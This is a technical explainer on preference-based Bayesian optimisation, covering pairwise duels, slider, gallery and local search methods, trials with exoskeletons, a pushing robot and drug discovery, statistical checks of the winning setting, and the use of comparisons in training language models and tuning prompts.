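The photograph has had two sliders so far, but Koyama and colleagues' photo tool has 12. With 21 positions each, 12 sliders give about 7 million billion versions, compared with 441 for two. Thirty duels can produce about a billion different sets of answers. Even if the owner never made a mistake, those answers could distinguish fewer than six positions on each of 12 sliders, compared with more than 30,000 on each of two.

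Each answer also reveals less about other settings. With a length scale of 0.2, two versions that differ by 0.1 on every slider have a correlation of 0.78 if there are two sliders, but only 0.22 if there are 12. The problem is smaller if some sliders hardly affect the picture, because the model can give those a long length scale. But it has to estimate which sliders those are from the same few answers.

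A program can search a small part of the space at a time, show more options per question, or base its questions on measured results instead of settings.

### Moving along a line

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) replaced the duel with a single slider. The program chooses a starting version and a direction of change, such as "more contrast" or a mixture of several changes. The person then moves the slider to the version they like best. Choosing among 21 positions provides up to 4.4 times as much information as choosing between two.

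In principle, the answer stands for infinitely many comparisons, because the chosen point beats every other point on the line. The program summarises them in one formula. With the length of the line scaled to 1, the likelihood of an answer is

exp(−average of Φ((f(other point) − f(chosen point)) / √2σ)),

where the average runs over the whole line. The quantity being averaged is the probability that the other point would have won a duel. It lies between 0 and 1, so a single answer can make one utility function at most 2.7 times as probable relative to another. The formula therefore gives the answer far less weight than "infinitely many comparisons" suggests. Mikkola and colleagues also mention an earlier slider method by Koyama's group, which recorded only two comparisons per answer. Adding more points from the line did not noticeably improve it.

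They tested the method on four artificial functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 inputs, using 100 questions per search. Every version of the line method beat pairwise comparisons, even the one that chose its lines at random. Changing one input at a time, in rotation, worked best on three of the functions, but letting the line run in any direction worked better on the function with 20 inputs.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of lines. Its pairwise method was González and colleagues' pair classifier, which needs a lot of data, rather than a utility model with a newer rule such as EUBO. The comparison also counts every question equally, although finding the best point on a line takes longer than choosing between two options.

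In one trial, two experts and a non-expert had to place a camphor molecule on a copper surface by adjusting three angles and three distances. Each completed two sessions of 24 questions, and a computer then refined each chosen position to the nearest stable one. The experts' positions led to energies between −1.01 and −1.03 electronvolts, where lower is better, compared with about −0.77 for the non-expert. A program that answered at random reached −0.96 in one of its four sessions. Both experts already knew the best position, so the trial shows that the method can record what an expert knows, but not that it helps anyone discover something new.

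Participants changed only one angle or distance at a time, because lines that change several things at once are harder to judge. A line search is worth using when the display responds instantly and each movement makes sense to the person.

### Choosing from a plane

Koyama and colleagues' Sequential Gallery extends the idea from a line to a plane, a flat two-dimensional slice through the space of 12 sliders. It shows 25 versions of the photograph in a five-by-five grid, and works as follows:

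1. Put the best version so far in the centre of the plane.
2. Put the version with the highest expected improvement at one corner. Choose the plane's other direction so that the average expected improvement across the plane is as high as possible.
3. Let the person click the best of the 25 versions. The grid then zooms in on that version and covers half the previous width. After four clicks, the search of this plane ends.
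4. Record that the final choice beat the centre and the four corners, refit the model, and build the next plane.

In simulations with 5 to 20 inputs, searching planes got closer to the maximum than searching the same number of lines. Planes chosen by the model also did better than random planes, but only after the first 1 to 10 rounds, depending on the function.

Six people then used the gallery on two photographs each. They reported being satisfied in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.4 planes. At about 15 seconds per plane, that is roughly 80 seconds per photograph. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that the gallery is better than ordinary sliders or that the model helped. On the simulated functions with 15 and 20 inputs, five rounds were too few for the model's planes to do clearly better than random ones.

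For the photograph with two sliders, a single plane covers every setting. The owner could look at 25 versions, zoom in a few times and finish without a model, which is probably faster than 30 duels. Duels are more useful if the differences are too small to see in thumbnails, or if the best setting lies in a narrow region that the first grid misses. With 12 sliders, the gallery is better than duels. Koyama and colleagues warn that Bayesian optimisation tends to perform poorly above about 20 parameters, and that a grid does not suit things people cannot take in at a glance, such as sounds.

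### Staying near a good setting

A robot can't show 25 ways of walking at once, so it still needs duels. Menn and colleagues, in their paper on local search, reduce the space by keeping new candidates close to a setting that already works. They tested three main methods:

- TuRPBO searches a box around the current best setting. With d parameters, the box doubles in width after d wins in a row by new candidates. It halves after d losses in a row, or after four if d is smaller than four.
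- GIPBO makes d comparisons near the current setting, uses them to estimate the direction in which utility rises fastest, and takes a step that way.
- PrefSQP also estimates how the slope changes, which helps it decide how far to go.

These methods need more answers than the owner of a photograph would give. With 12 sliders, GIPBO would use 12 duels for each step, so 30 duels would allow only two steps. TuRPBO's box could halve at most twice in the same 30 duels, so much of the search would still cover a wide area.

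Menn and colleagues allowed about ten comparisons per parameter. On artificial functions with up to 96 parameters, the local methods did best when there were many parameters and the utility changed over short distances. On very smooth functions, their advantage was smaller and they sometimes got stuck near a poor starting point.

The researchers also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, one with 33 parameters and one with 102. Each search started from the best of a set of random settings, five per parameter. The simulator's score for each trial served as the hidden utility. The table shows averages over ten runs. GIPBOr is a version of GIPBO that picks nearby points at random, because calculating the most informative ones took about four hours per run with 32 inputs.

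| Method | Best score, 33 parameters | Total score, 33 parameters | Best score, 102 parameters | Total score, 102 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |
| EUBO | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| GIPBOr | 453 | 82,143 | 267 | 40,389 |
| PrefSQP | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| TuRPBO | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |

With 102 parameters, EUBO's best setting was hardly better than the best random one, while TuRPBO's scored more than twice as high. With 33 parameters, TuRPBO's lead over EUBO could easily be due to chance, since scores varied by about 300 between runs. The differences in total score are much larger, because the local methods avoided most of the bad trials. Even PrefSQP, whose best setting was worse than EUBO's, had a total score 11 times as high. Avoiding bad trials matters for a real robot, which may fall over in one.

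The good starting point was essential. When the searches started from two random settings, the gradient-based methods found worse settings than random search, and TuRPBO did no better than random search on the smaller robot. No people took part, and the larger task would have required about 1,000 answers from one person. Local search is worth considering when someone already has a working controller, wants to adjust dozens of parameters, and can supply hundreds of comparisons.

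### Ranking several options

A program can show more than two options in each question instead of restricting the search. A ranking of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise results. If the owner ranks four photographs as A, B, C, D, the program gets six results: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. If the owner only picks A as the best, the program gets just the three results involving A.

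The program should not treat the six pairwise results from a ranking of four versions as separate duels. If the versions are equally good, each of the 24 possible rankings has a probability of 1/24. Multiplying the probabilities of six even duels gives 1/64 instead, because that calculation assumes the owner forms a new impression of each version for every comparison. The model would become overconfident, as it does when the owner remembers impressions from earlier duels.

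In *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020) gave each option one noisy impression per list and calculated the probability that the impressions would fall in the observed order. When only the best option is chosen, the calculation takes each possible impression of the winner, multiplies the probabilities that the other options fall below it, and averages the results. They also tried a faster approximation that ignores the fact that comparisons within a list share impressions, but its error bars were too narrow in their worked example.

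Their simulations compared lists of two to six options on functions with up to four inputs. For the same total number of options, list length made no clear difference to the result. Menn and colleagues found the same when they let EUBO propose one, two or four new options at a time. Longer lists therefore reduce the number of questions but not the number of options someone has to produce. For example, 60 photographs could be split into 30 duels or 10 lists of six. The lists would save the owner time only if each took less than three times as long as a duel.

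Picking the best option worked almost as well as ranking all of them. In tests with four options, the choice of acquisition function made more difference than whether the feedback was a winner or a full ranking. The exact order of the losers helps little in finding the best setting, and ranking them takes the person extra effort. It therefore makes sense to ask only for the winner, unless the whole ranking is of interest.

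These simulations gave the model an unrealistic advantage, because Siivola and colleagues set its length scales using 2,500 exact function values. On real data about sushi and sweets, their methods barely beat random search, which they attribute to noise. Lists are most useful when options come in batches anyway, as when a kitchen makes six versions of a dish that people have to taste fresh.

### Asking about outcomes instead of settings

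Sometimes each trial produces several measurements, and it is hard to decide how to weigh them. Suppose a tram's controller has ten parameters. A test run takes half a day and measures the tram's average speed and a comfort score from 0 to 100, based on how much the carriage shakes. An ordinary PBO program would learn the operator's preferences over the ten parameters, and the operator could compare a new setting with others only after a test run.

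Lin and colleagues use two models. One is trained on test runs and predicts the measurements from the settings. The other is trained on comparisons and predicts the operator's utility from the measurements. The operator can then compare any combinations of speed and comfort, including ones that no test run has produced.

In the tram example, suppose one run reached 30 km/h with a comfort score of 50, and another reached 24 km/h with a score of 80. For simplicity, assume that the operator makes no errors and that each extra km/h is always worth the same number of comfort points, w.

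1. The operator prefers the slower, smoother run. Its extra 30 points are worth more than 6 km/h, so w is less than 5.
2. The program describes an imaginary run at 27 km/h with a score of 68. The operator prefers it to the smoother run. The extra 3 km/h are worth more than 12 points, so w is greater than 4.
3. The first model predicts that one new setting would give 29 km/h and a score of 61, and another 26 km/h and 75. Both would be better than anything so far. The faster one is better only if w is above 4.67, so the program asks the operator to compare the two predictions. It then tests the preferred setting.

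The last two questions take a few seconds each and need no test run. A Gaussian process serves the same purpose without assuming a constant w, so an extra km/h can matter less when the tram is already fast.

The questions should be about results that the tram could plausibly achieve, because asking about a ride that is both very fast and perfectly smooth would waste the operator's time. Lin and colleagues therefore draw a random function from the first model, treat its predictions as the achievable results, and use EUBO to choose a pair from them. In their tests, questions drawn from the full range of each measurement usually did worse than this method.

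In tests on four simulated design problems with 4 to 7 parameters and 3 to 9 outcomes, the method found better designs than ordinary PBO and than a search for a range of good compromises that didn't ask about preferences. The simulated decision-makers answered 75 questions and chose the worse option 10% of the time. Asking all 75 questions in one session, after the first batch of experiments, worked about as well as spreading them over three sessions, so an operator would need to be interrupted only once.

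Three of the four problems had more outcomes than parameters, so the method's advantage does not depend on giving the utility model fewer inputs. It probably comes from using the measurements themselves, which ordinary PBO does not use, and from being able to include untested results in the comparisons.

A later method, described in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, adds the assumption that improving an outcome never lowers utility. With this assumption, the operator's second answer also implies that 28 km/h with a score of 70 would beat 24 km/h with 80. An ordinary Gaussian process does not have this rule built in. The method enforces it by training eight small neural networks with only positive weights, and uses the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty.

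It beat the Gaussian process version on six test problems, although a simple linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. The assumption explains only part of the improvement, because the networks still beat the Gaussian process without it. The assumption would be wrong for some outcomes. Lin and colleagues give the example of a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible.

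In the 2025 method, people compare only results that experiments have already produced, so that they aren't disappointed by options that turn out to be impossible. This restriction made the Gaussian process version worse. If experiments are expensive, it may be better to include hypothetical results and tell people that these are only predictions.

Both methods assume that one utility function explains all the answers. But the tram operator might care most about speed at rush hour and about comfort at night. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for several patterns of preference and chooses questions that help to tell them apart. It then looks for the setting with the highest average utility across the patterns. If the tram can use different settings at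 different times, a separate search for each time would be simpler.

Learning preferences over outcomes is worth the extra model when trials are slow and the measurements cover everything the person cares about. If passengers also dislike a squeal that no sensor records, the program cannot take it into account. The method does not suit the photograph, because a new version takes almost no time to produce and no available measurement captures whether it looks good.

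## Trials with people, and how to check the winner

In most of the searches described so far, a formula supplied the answers instead of a person. Trials with real people are much smaller, and few test against a strong alternative method. Besides the food-extrusion trial, the main examples come from robotics, devices that help people walk, and drug discovery. None of these trials tested an optimiser that used people's ratings, so they can't show whether duels find better settings than ratings do. Ou and colleagues' study of photographs and summaries tested both, but with a different optimiser for each.

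### A robot that pushes a block

In *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm pushes a square block to a target. Four parameters control how quickly the robot corrects the block's position, its angle and the point of contact. An expert watched two pushes at a time and chose the better one. Each search had 15 duels, or 30 pushes. The researchers ran three searches with EUBO and three with each of two other acquisition functions.

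The baseline formula combined the duration of the push, the final distance from the target and the jerkiness of the movement. The expert's first version gave too much weight to speed. The researchers adjusted the weights until the pushes the expert liked best also had the best scores, and repeated the searches using the formula to choose the winners. The expert's judgement still often differed from the adjusted formula's scores, though rarely for the best tenth of the pushes. De Witte and colleagues conclude that experts cannot write down a formula that fully matches their own judgement. Some of the disagreement could also be random error in the expert's choices, which the researchers could have measured by repeating duels.

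The searches found settings that satisfied the expert. EUBO did best on average, but this is weak evidence for a ranking because each method had only three searches and performance was measured with the adjusted formula.

The researchers also fitted one utility model to all the expert's answers and ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation on it. The resulting settings had higher modelled utility than those from the preference searches. This is unsurprising, because ordinary Bayesian optimisation was maximising the same measure that the researchers used to compare the methods. The expert also watched the new pushes and agreed with the model's predictions. This is more informative, but the expert did not compare the new pushes with the earlier winners in blind duels.

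### Exoskeletons and a powered knee

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that helps the wearer move. It suits preference learning because comfort is hard to measure, but every comparison takes physical effort.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) began with a single parameter, step length. Three people each tried 20 gaits, compared each with the one before, and could also suggest longer or shorter steps. They then walked with the model's best, middling and worst step lengths in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's. The chance of all three matching by guessing is 1 in 216, but telling the best setting from the worst is an easy test.

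The same group moved on to six parameters in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020). After 30 gaits, the wearer compared the model's top-ranked gait with four random gaits, without knowing that the search had ended. Liu, Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a hip exoskeleton at three walking speeds in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026). In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2026), Taddei, Koppen and colleagues used EUBO to tune a powered artificial knee. The search covered a grid of settings for three people, two of them able-bodied and wearing an adaptor, and a continuous range for a fourth.

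| Trial | People | Parameters | Comparisons per search | Fresh duels won against random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton gait | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 | 20 of 24 |
| Hip exoskeleton | 5 | 6 | 20 | 136 of 150 |
| Powered knee, grid | 3 | 4 | Up to 15, after 5 opening duels | 25 of 27 |
| Powered knee, continuous | 1 | 4 | Up to 40, after 15 opening duels | 6 of 9 |

The last three counts are calculated from percentages. Liu and colleagues describe their test as two comparisons in one part of their paper and five in another, but only five fits their figures of 90.7% overall and 96.7% for one participant.

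Taken together, the first three results are far better than chance, but results for individuals are much less certain. In the 2020 trial, four people preferred the model's choice in all four duels, and each had a 6% chance of doing so by guessing. One person preferred it only once. For the fourth person in the knee trial, the model's choice won six of nine duels, and the chance of at least six wins by guessing is 25%.

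Random settings are also easy to beat. If people made no mistakes, the best of ten random settings would beat an eleventh 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. Human errors would lower that figure somewhat, but a win rate of about 90% against random settings still doesn't show that the model helped, because someone who kept the best of ten random settings might have done as well.

Some of the losses may not matter. Liu and colleagues found that people were less likely to pick the winner when the random setting resembled it. The fourth knee user's winners lost three duels, and in two of them the knee bent to almost the same angle with both settings.

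As a useful check, Taddei and colleagues also had each person run the search three times. The results varied widely. The fourth participant's searches put the start of the knee's swing at 43%, 53% and 60% of the walking cycle, in an allowed range of 40% to 60%. Either several settings felt equally good or the searches had not finished. Duels between the three winners would have helped to show which.

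In Liu and colleagues' trial, people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy walking with the optimised assistance than with the motors off, and 8.6% to 13.0% less than without the device. These results show that the assistance helped, but not that the optimised setting helped more than others would have. In a more direct comparison with two people, muscle activity was about 20% higher with random settings than with the optimised ones.

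A better baseline would be letting people tune the device themselves. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, let 11 people adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton by remote control. They found settings they liked in 11 minutes on average, after trying about 30. Liu and colleagues' sessions took 21 minutes for six parameters, and the grid searches for the knee took 8.5 minutes for four. The devices differ too much to tell from these times which method is faster. The same people would have to use both methods on one device, then compare the two results without knowing which was which.

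### A chemist's choices

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) used preferences to search a library of 100,000 molecules for possible drugs. A common method ranks molecules by how strongly they are predicted to bind to a target protein. Chemists also care about properties such as toxicity and how long a drug stays in the body, so they have to decide how much binding strength to give up to improve these properties.

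One chemist made 2,200 comparisons between molecules in about 10 hours, or about one every 16 seconds. The model learned a utility from four properties for one target protein and five for the other. The program then chose which molecules to examine, up to 6% of the library.

The researchers measured success by how many known drugs the program found. For the first protein it found 16 of 37, or about 43%, compared with 22% for a search based on binding strength alone. For the second it found 37 of 58, though the paper's conclusion gives 36 of 57. Examining 6% of the library at random would find about two for the first protein and three for the second.

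An advantage of this test is that its result does not depend on the chemist's opinion of the winner. But the baseline used only one property, so the improvement may come from considering more properties rather than from learning preferences. A search that combined the same properties with fixed weights would have distinguished between these explanations. The chemist could also see the structure of each molecule and may have recognised some of the drugs, which would have taught the model what properties those drugs have. The researchers ran the search only twice for the first protein and once for the second.

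### Naming a winner without a score

After the last duel, the program has to recommend one setting, although nobody has given any setting a score. It usually picks the setting with the highest expected utility, also called the posterior mean, as the 2020 exoskeleton trial did. This rule uses all the answers and can recommend a setting the person has never tried, so the person should try that setting before accepting it.

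González and colleagues instead choose the option with the highest soft-Copeland score, which is its average chance of winning a duel. This favours options whose utility estimates have little uncertainty. Suppose most versions of the photograph have a utility of 0, and the comparison noise √2σ is 1. Version A has a utility of 1.0, with almost no uncertainty. Version B has an expected utility of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 2. B has the higher expected utility, but it has only a 70% chance of beating an ordinary version, while A has an 84% chance, so A has the higher soft-Copeland score. If the owner still has comparisons left, testing B further makes more sense than choosing between the rules.

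POP-BO returns the candidate from the duel whose utility gap was least uncertain when the program chose the pair. Suppose the candidate's plausible lead over the reference was between 0.1 and 0.4. POP-BO chooses the candidate with the largest plausible lead, so no other setting could have led the reference by more than 0.4. The candidate led by at least 0.1, so it can be at most 0.3 worse than the best setting. This reasoning gives the rule its mathematical guarantee. But after 30 duels, even the smallest uncertainty may be large, and the rule can return a candidate that lost its duel. For the photograph, the setting with the highest expected utility is a better choice.

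The simplest rule is to keep the winner of the latest duel, as Taddei and colleagues did in their grid searches. But if the search runs out of questions, a mistaken last answer can replace the best setting with a worse one.

### When to stop

Stopping after a fixed number of questions is the easiest rule, and it protects the person from fatigue. It also prevents the researcher from continuing until the result looks good. But the search may end too early or waste questions after it has found a good setting.

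The program can instead stop once its recommendation is stable. Taddei and colleagues ended the grid searches when the same setting won three duels in a row. But a person who tossed a coin every time would meet this condition within 15 duels 68% of the time, so meeting it is weak evidence that someone has found a favourite. In the continuous search, the program stopped when the setting with the highest expected utility stayed within 10% of the same point for five rounds. That rule uses all the answers, but the recommendation can also stay stable because the program keeps asking about one small area. It is therefore worth trying one or two candidates from a still uncertain part of the range before stopping.

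Repeated ties are a third signal. Taddei and colleagues' participants sometimes struggled to tell settings apart near the end of a search. If the owner of the photograph can't see any difference between the best version and its neighbours, more duels between them won't help, though there may still be a better version elsewhere. With a tie threshold of half the comparison noise, two equally good versions tie only 38% of the time, and three times in a row only 6% of the time. The program should therefore count ties over several rounds instead of waiting for an unbroken run.

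Another approach is to avoid pairs that participants can't tell apart. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (2025) first measured just-noticeable differences for the suit's two parameters, then used them to choose the 12 comparisons in each search. The preferred settings were consistent for each participant but differed between participants.

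For the photograph, a budget of 30 duels is enough. The owner could stop earlier if the recommendation has barely moved for five rounds and a candidate from a distant part of the square has lost.

### Why the search's own answers are not a test

The winner's record during the search tends to overstate how good it is, because the record includes whatever luck helped to select it, as with the adaptively paired school essays. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each has four duels against separate opponents of the same quality. There is a 48% chance that at least one version wins all four, but it would win only about half of its duels in a new set.

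A version's win count also depends on its opponents. The acquisition function chooses candidates to learn from, and some of them turn out to be bad. A version that won 12 of 15 duels during the search may have beaten several dark, cold pictures and never been compared with the original photograph.

A rise in the model's estimated utility is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues plot this estimate over 20 rounds as a sign that their method converges, but it tends to rise whatever the person answers, even if they click at random. In the earlier example of the warm and neutral versions, the winner's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.28 after one duel, whichever version wins.

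Holding back some answers is a better check. Dang and colleagues fitted their model to 80% of 1,200 comparisons, and it correctly predicted about 80% of the rest. This shows that the model had learned something about the chemist's preferences in general. It does not test the recommended option, because a model can predict most comparisons correctly and still be wrong about which option is best.

### Checking the winner with fresh duels

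The most direct test is to compare the winner with a sensible alternative in duels that were not used in the search. The first alternative should be the starting setting, because the search may not have improved on it. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one participant's preferences guided an evolutionary search over four parameters, but at the end the participant ranked the starting setting above both the search's result and a generic setting.

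The second opponent should be a setting that an expert, or the user, chose by hand in about the same time as the search took. Beating the starting setting shows that the search improved the photograph, but this second comparison can show whether the search was worth using.

In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) tuned six parameters for eight people from 12 comparisons each, using a model that treats utility as a weighted sum of the parameters. The participants then compared their preferred setting with an altered version of it, in random order, and generally stuck to their choice. This shows that changing the setting makes it worse, but a much better setting could still exist elsewhere.

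For the photograph, the test could work as follows:

1. Fix the winner, the opponent and the number of duels before starting.
2. Put the winner on the left in half the duels and on the right in the other half, in random order.
3. Do not tell the person which version is which.
4. Count all the answers, and do not add them to the model until the test is over.

Suppose the winner beats the original in 15 of 20 duels. If the two were equally good, each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of results would be equally likely. The number of sequences with at least 15 wins is

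15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700,

where the terms count the ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins. Dividing by 1,048,576 gives 2.1%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Fourteen wins would be less convincing, because equally good versions would produce 14 or more 5.8% of the time.

The result is weaker evidence of how large the improvement is. With 15 wins in 20, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The test can also miss a real improvement, because a version that wins 76% of duels in the long run has only a 66% chance of winning at least 15 of 20.

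The calculation assumes independent answers, but an owner who sees the same two photographs 20 times may repeat the first choice, so 20 identical answers could be little more evidence than one. Spreading the duels over several days helps a little. A company testing its photo tool would do better to ask 20 users to each compare their own winner with their own starting photograph once. If 15 of them chose the winner, that would be good evidence that the tool usually improves photographs, though it wouldn't show that any particular user's search had worked.

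Twenty extra duels are also a lot for someone who has just answered 30. With only five, the winner would have to take all five to pass, which a version only as good as its opponent would do 3% of the time. But a version that wins 76% of duels would pass only 25% of the time. For a single photograph, it is enough for the person to compare the winner with the original again the next day and decide whether it is worth keeping.

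A medical device setting that wins its duels convincingly still needs other checks. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, studied nine people who had difficulty walking after a stroke. The patients compared settings of a device that stimulates the calf muscle, and 36 clinicians compared videos of them walking. According to the fitted models, the most preferred settings scored poorly on measures of walking quality, and the settings that were best for walking scored poorly on preference. Anyone tuning such a device should measure the patient's walking as well as asking which setting feels better.

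## Use in training AI models

Companies that build AI language models also learn from comparisons, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. They use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe its standard form in *ActiveUltraFeedback*:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, the text a user types in.
2. A person picks the better answer.
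3. A program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score.
4. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

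### What it shares with PBO, and where it differs

The reward model's score is a latent utility, and the logistic link connects it to the answers to the comparisons as in PBO, but most other parts of the two methods differ.

| | Tuning the photograph | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | One person | Many labellers |
| Number of comparisons | About 30 | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
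| Choice of pairs | One at a time, using earlier answers | Often in bulk, before training starts |
| Model of the utility | Gaussian process | Neural network |
| Result | One best setting | A policy, which has to answer any prompt well |

A single reward model trained on comparisons from many labellers treats differences in their tastes as random error. Because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, the scores also have a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt. Scores for answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem, therefore can't be compared.

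Collecting pairs in bulk has a more serious drawback. If people compare only answers from the original language model, training may move towards answers unlike any they have judged, and nobody corrects the reward model's mistakes about them. A PBO program, by contrast, shows each promising candidate to the person, who can reject it. Collecting new comparisons during training, known as online training, brings the process closer to the PBO loop.

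### Choosing the comparisons

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* adds two parts of PBO to reinforcement learning from human feedback: an estimate of uncertainty and an acquisition function. It estimates uncertainty with the Laplace approximation, which needs a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with 70 million parameters, the matrix would have about 5 quadrillion entries, so the method estimates uncertainty only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters and needs about 262,000 entries.

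The program chooses pairs using a version of dueling Thompson sampling that selects the second answer for both strength and uncertainty. A weight α sets the balance, from 0 for uncertainty only to 1 for strength only.

The researchers first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard artificial problem. With two inputs, its final error was 44% lower than that of PBO with a Gaussian process. The difference was partly due to speed, since PBO completed only about 850 queries in the ten hours allowed, while the new method completed all of its allotted queries. With five inputs, the new method reached PBO's final error 200 queries sooner. With ten inputs, PBO ran out of memory after 650 queries.

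The language-model test compared the two methods using the same number of labels for each, and measured how often the reward model predicted the preferred answer on new pairs. It did not measure how many labels the method saves. After 1,400 comparisons, all five settings of α beat random pairs, and the best reached 59.7% against 56.1%, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Random pairs did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. Another reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers did not test whether the language model's answers improved.

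*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses a different inconvenience, the need to have people available after every trial. Its program gathers a batch of pairs before asking for any judgements, then selects the most informative ones, which several people can judge at the same time. Each option is a whole run of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

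The selection uses *D-optimal design*, which favours pairs that shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the two features are how steady the pole is and how little the cart moves. The program measures its information by the determinant of a matrix that starts as the identity, with determinant 1. Comparing two runs that differ only in steadiness, by 1, raises the determinant to 2. A second such comparison would raise it to 3, but comparing runs that differ only in cart movement, by 1, would raise it to 4, so the program selects the cart-movement comparison. It stops once the selected pairs are as informative as the whole batch would have been.

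On a simulated cart and pole, the method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. It used at most 150 comparisons, while ordinary training used 4.9 million evaluations of the true reward. The method still needed a lot of simulated practice, scored using the learned reward. The task was also simple, and a formula supplied the preferences.

### Does choosing pairs help language models?

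The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win each possible comparison. The program then requested a comparison of the pair on which these predictions varied most, which is González and colleagues' pure exploration rule applied to language models. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

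With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched bulk training with 200,000. Part of the gain came from online training, which did much better than bulk training even with random pairs. The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation from experiments with at most 200,000. A reward model trained on real human choices both simulated the labellers and judged the final answers. If it has quirks that people do not share, this test would reward the language model for learning them.

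Melikidze and colleagues found that the same kind of rule can do worse than random choice. They collected answers from 30 language models, used several rules to pick one pair of answers per prompt, and trained the same model on each resulting dataset. The table shows, in percentage points, the language model's average gain on four tests after DPO and a separately trained reward model's gain on one test.

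| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain win rate | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best answers under two random draws | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Leader and follower (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Best under one draw, worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The second column can vary by about 0.8 points by chance and the third by about 2, so the differences in the language model's results are mostly real. Choosing 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with either of the last two rules gave better language models than using 60,000 random pairs.

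MaxMinLCB and the two random draws found good answers, but they often paired one good answer with another. Such pairs suit a search for the best photograph, but they are less useful for DPO, which learns from the contrast between the winner and the loser. Two strong answers differ little, and their labels are less reliable because a judge chooses between them almost at random.

This may also explain why uncertain pairs worked for Asghari and colleagues. They collected a label for the uncertain pair, but they also trained the language model on pairs of its answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, so their method did not depend on the labelled pair for contrast.

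For reward models, the best rule is less clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. This agrees with the earlier calculation that evenly matched duels give the most information about the gap between two options. Yet Melikidze and colleagues got their best reward models from pairs with large gaps too. A reward model has to generalise to new prompts, and clear examples of good and bad answers may help more with that than a precise measurement of one gap.

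Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active choice in online DPO. Their rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap according to the model itself. Models trained with this rule won no more often than those trained on random choices, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did prevent some failures. When the researchers trained one small model to be harmless, its scores on general tests fell by almost 10 points on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but did not fall with the active rule.

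This rule also sought large gaps, so gap size alone cannot explain why it failed where Melikidze and colleagues' rules succeeded. The source of the answers probably matters, because thirty models of different sizes produce both very good and very bad answers, while one model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the largest models.

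### Tuning a prompt by duels

Tuning the instructions given to a language model is closer to the photograph task, because the aim is to find one best option. Kayal and colleagues name it as an application of PBO. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, run two candidate instructions on the same input and ask a language model which output is better. They choose which instructions to compare by random draws from the estimated win rates, and regularly add new candidates by rewriting the current best one.

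Like Sparring, this is a bandit method, with no Gaussian process to link similar options. It compensates by running more duels, which a model can judge quickly. In one set of tests it ran 50 duels per round, and ten rounds took three to four and a half minutes, including the time to produce the outputs. A person working at the pace of the Meta staff in Lin and colleagues' pilot studies would take one to two hours to judge 500 duels.

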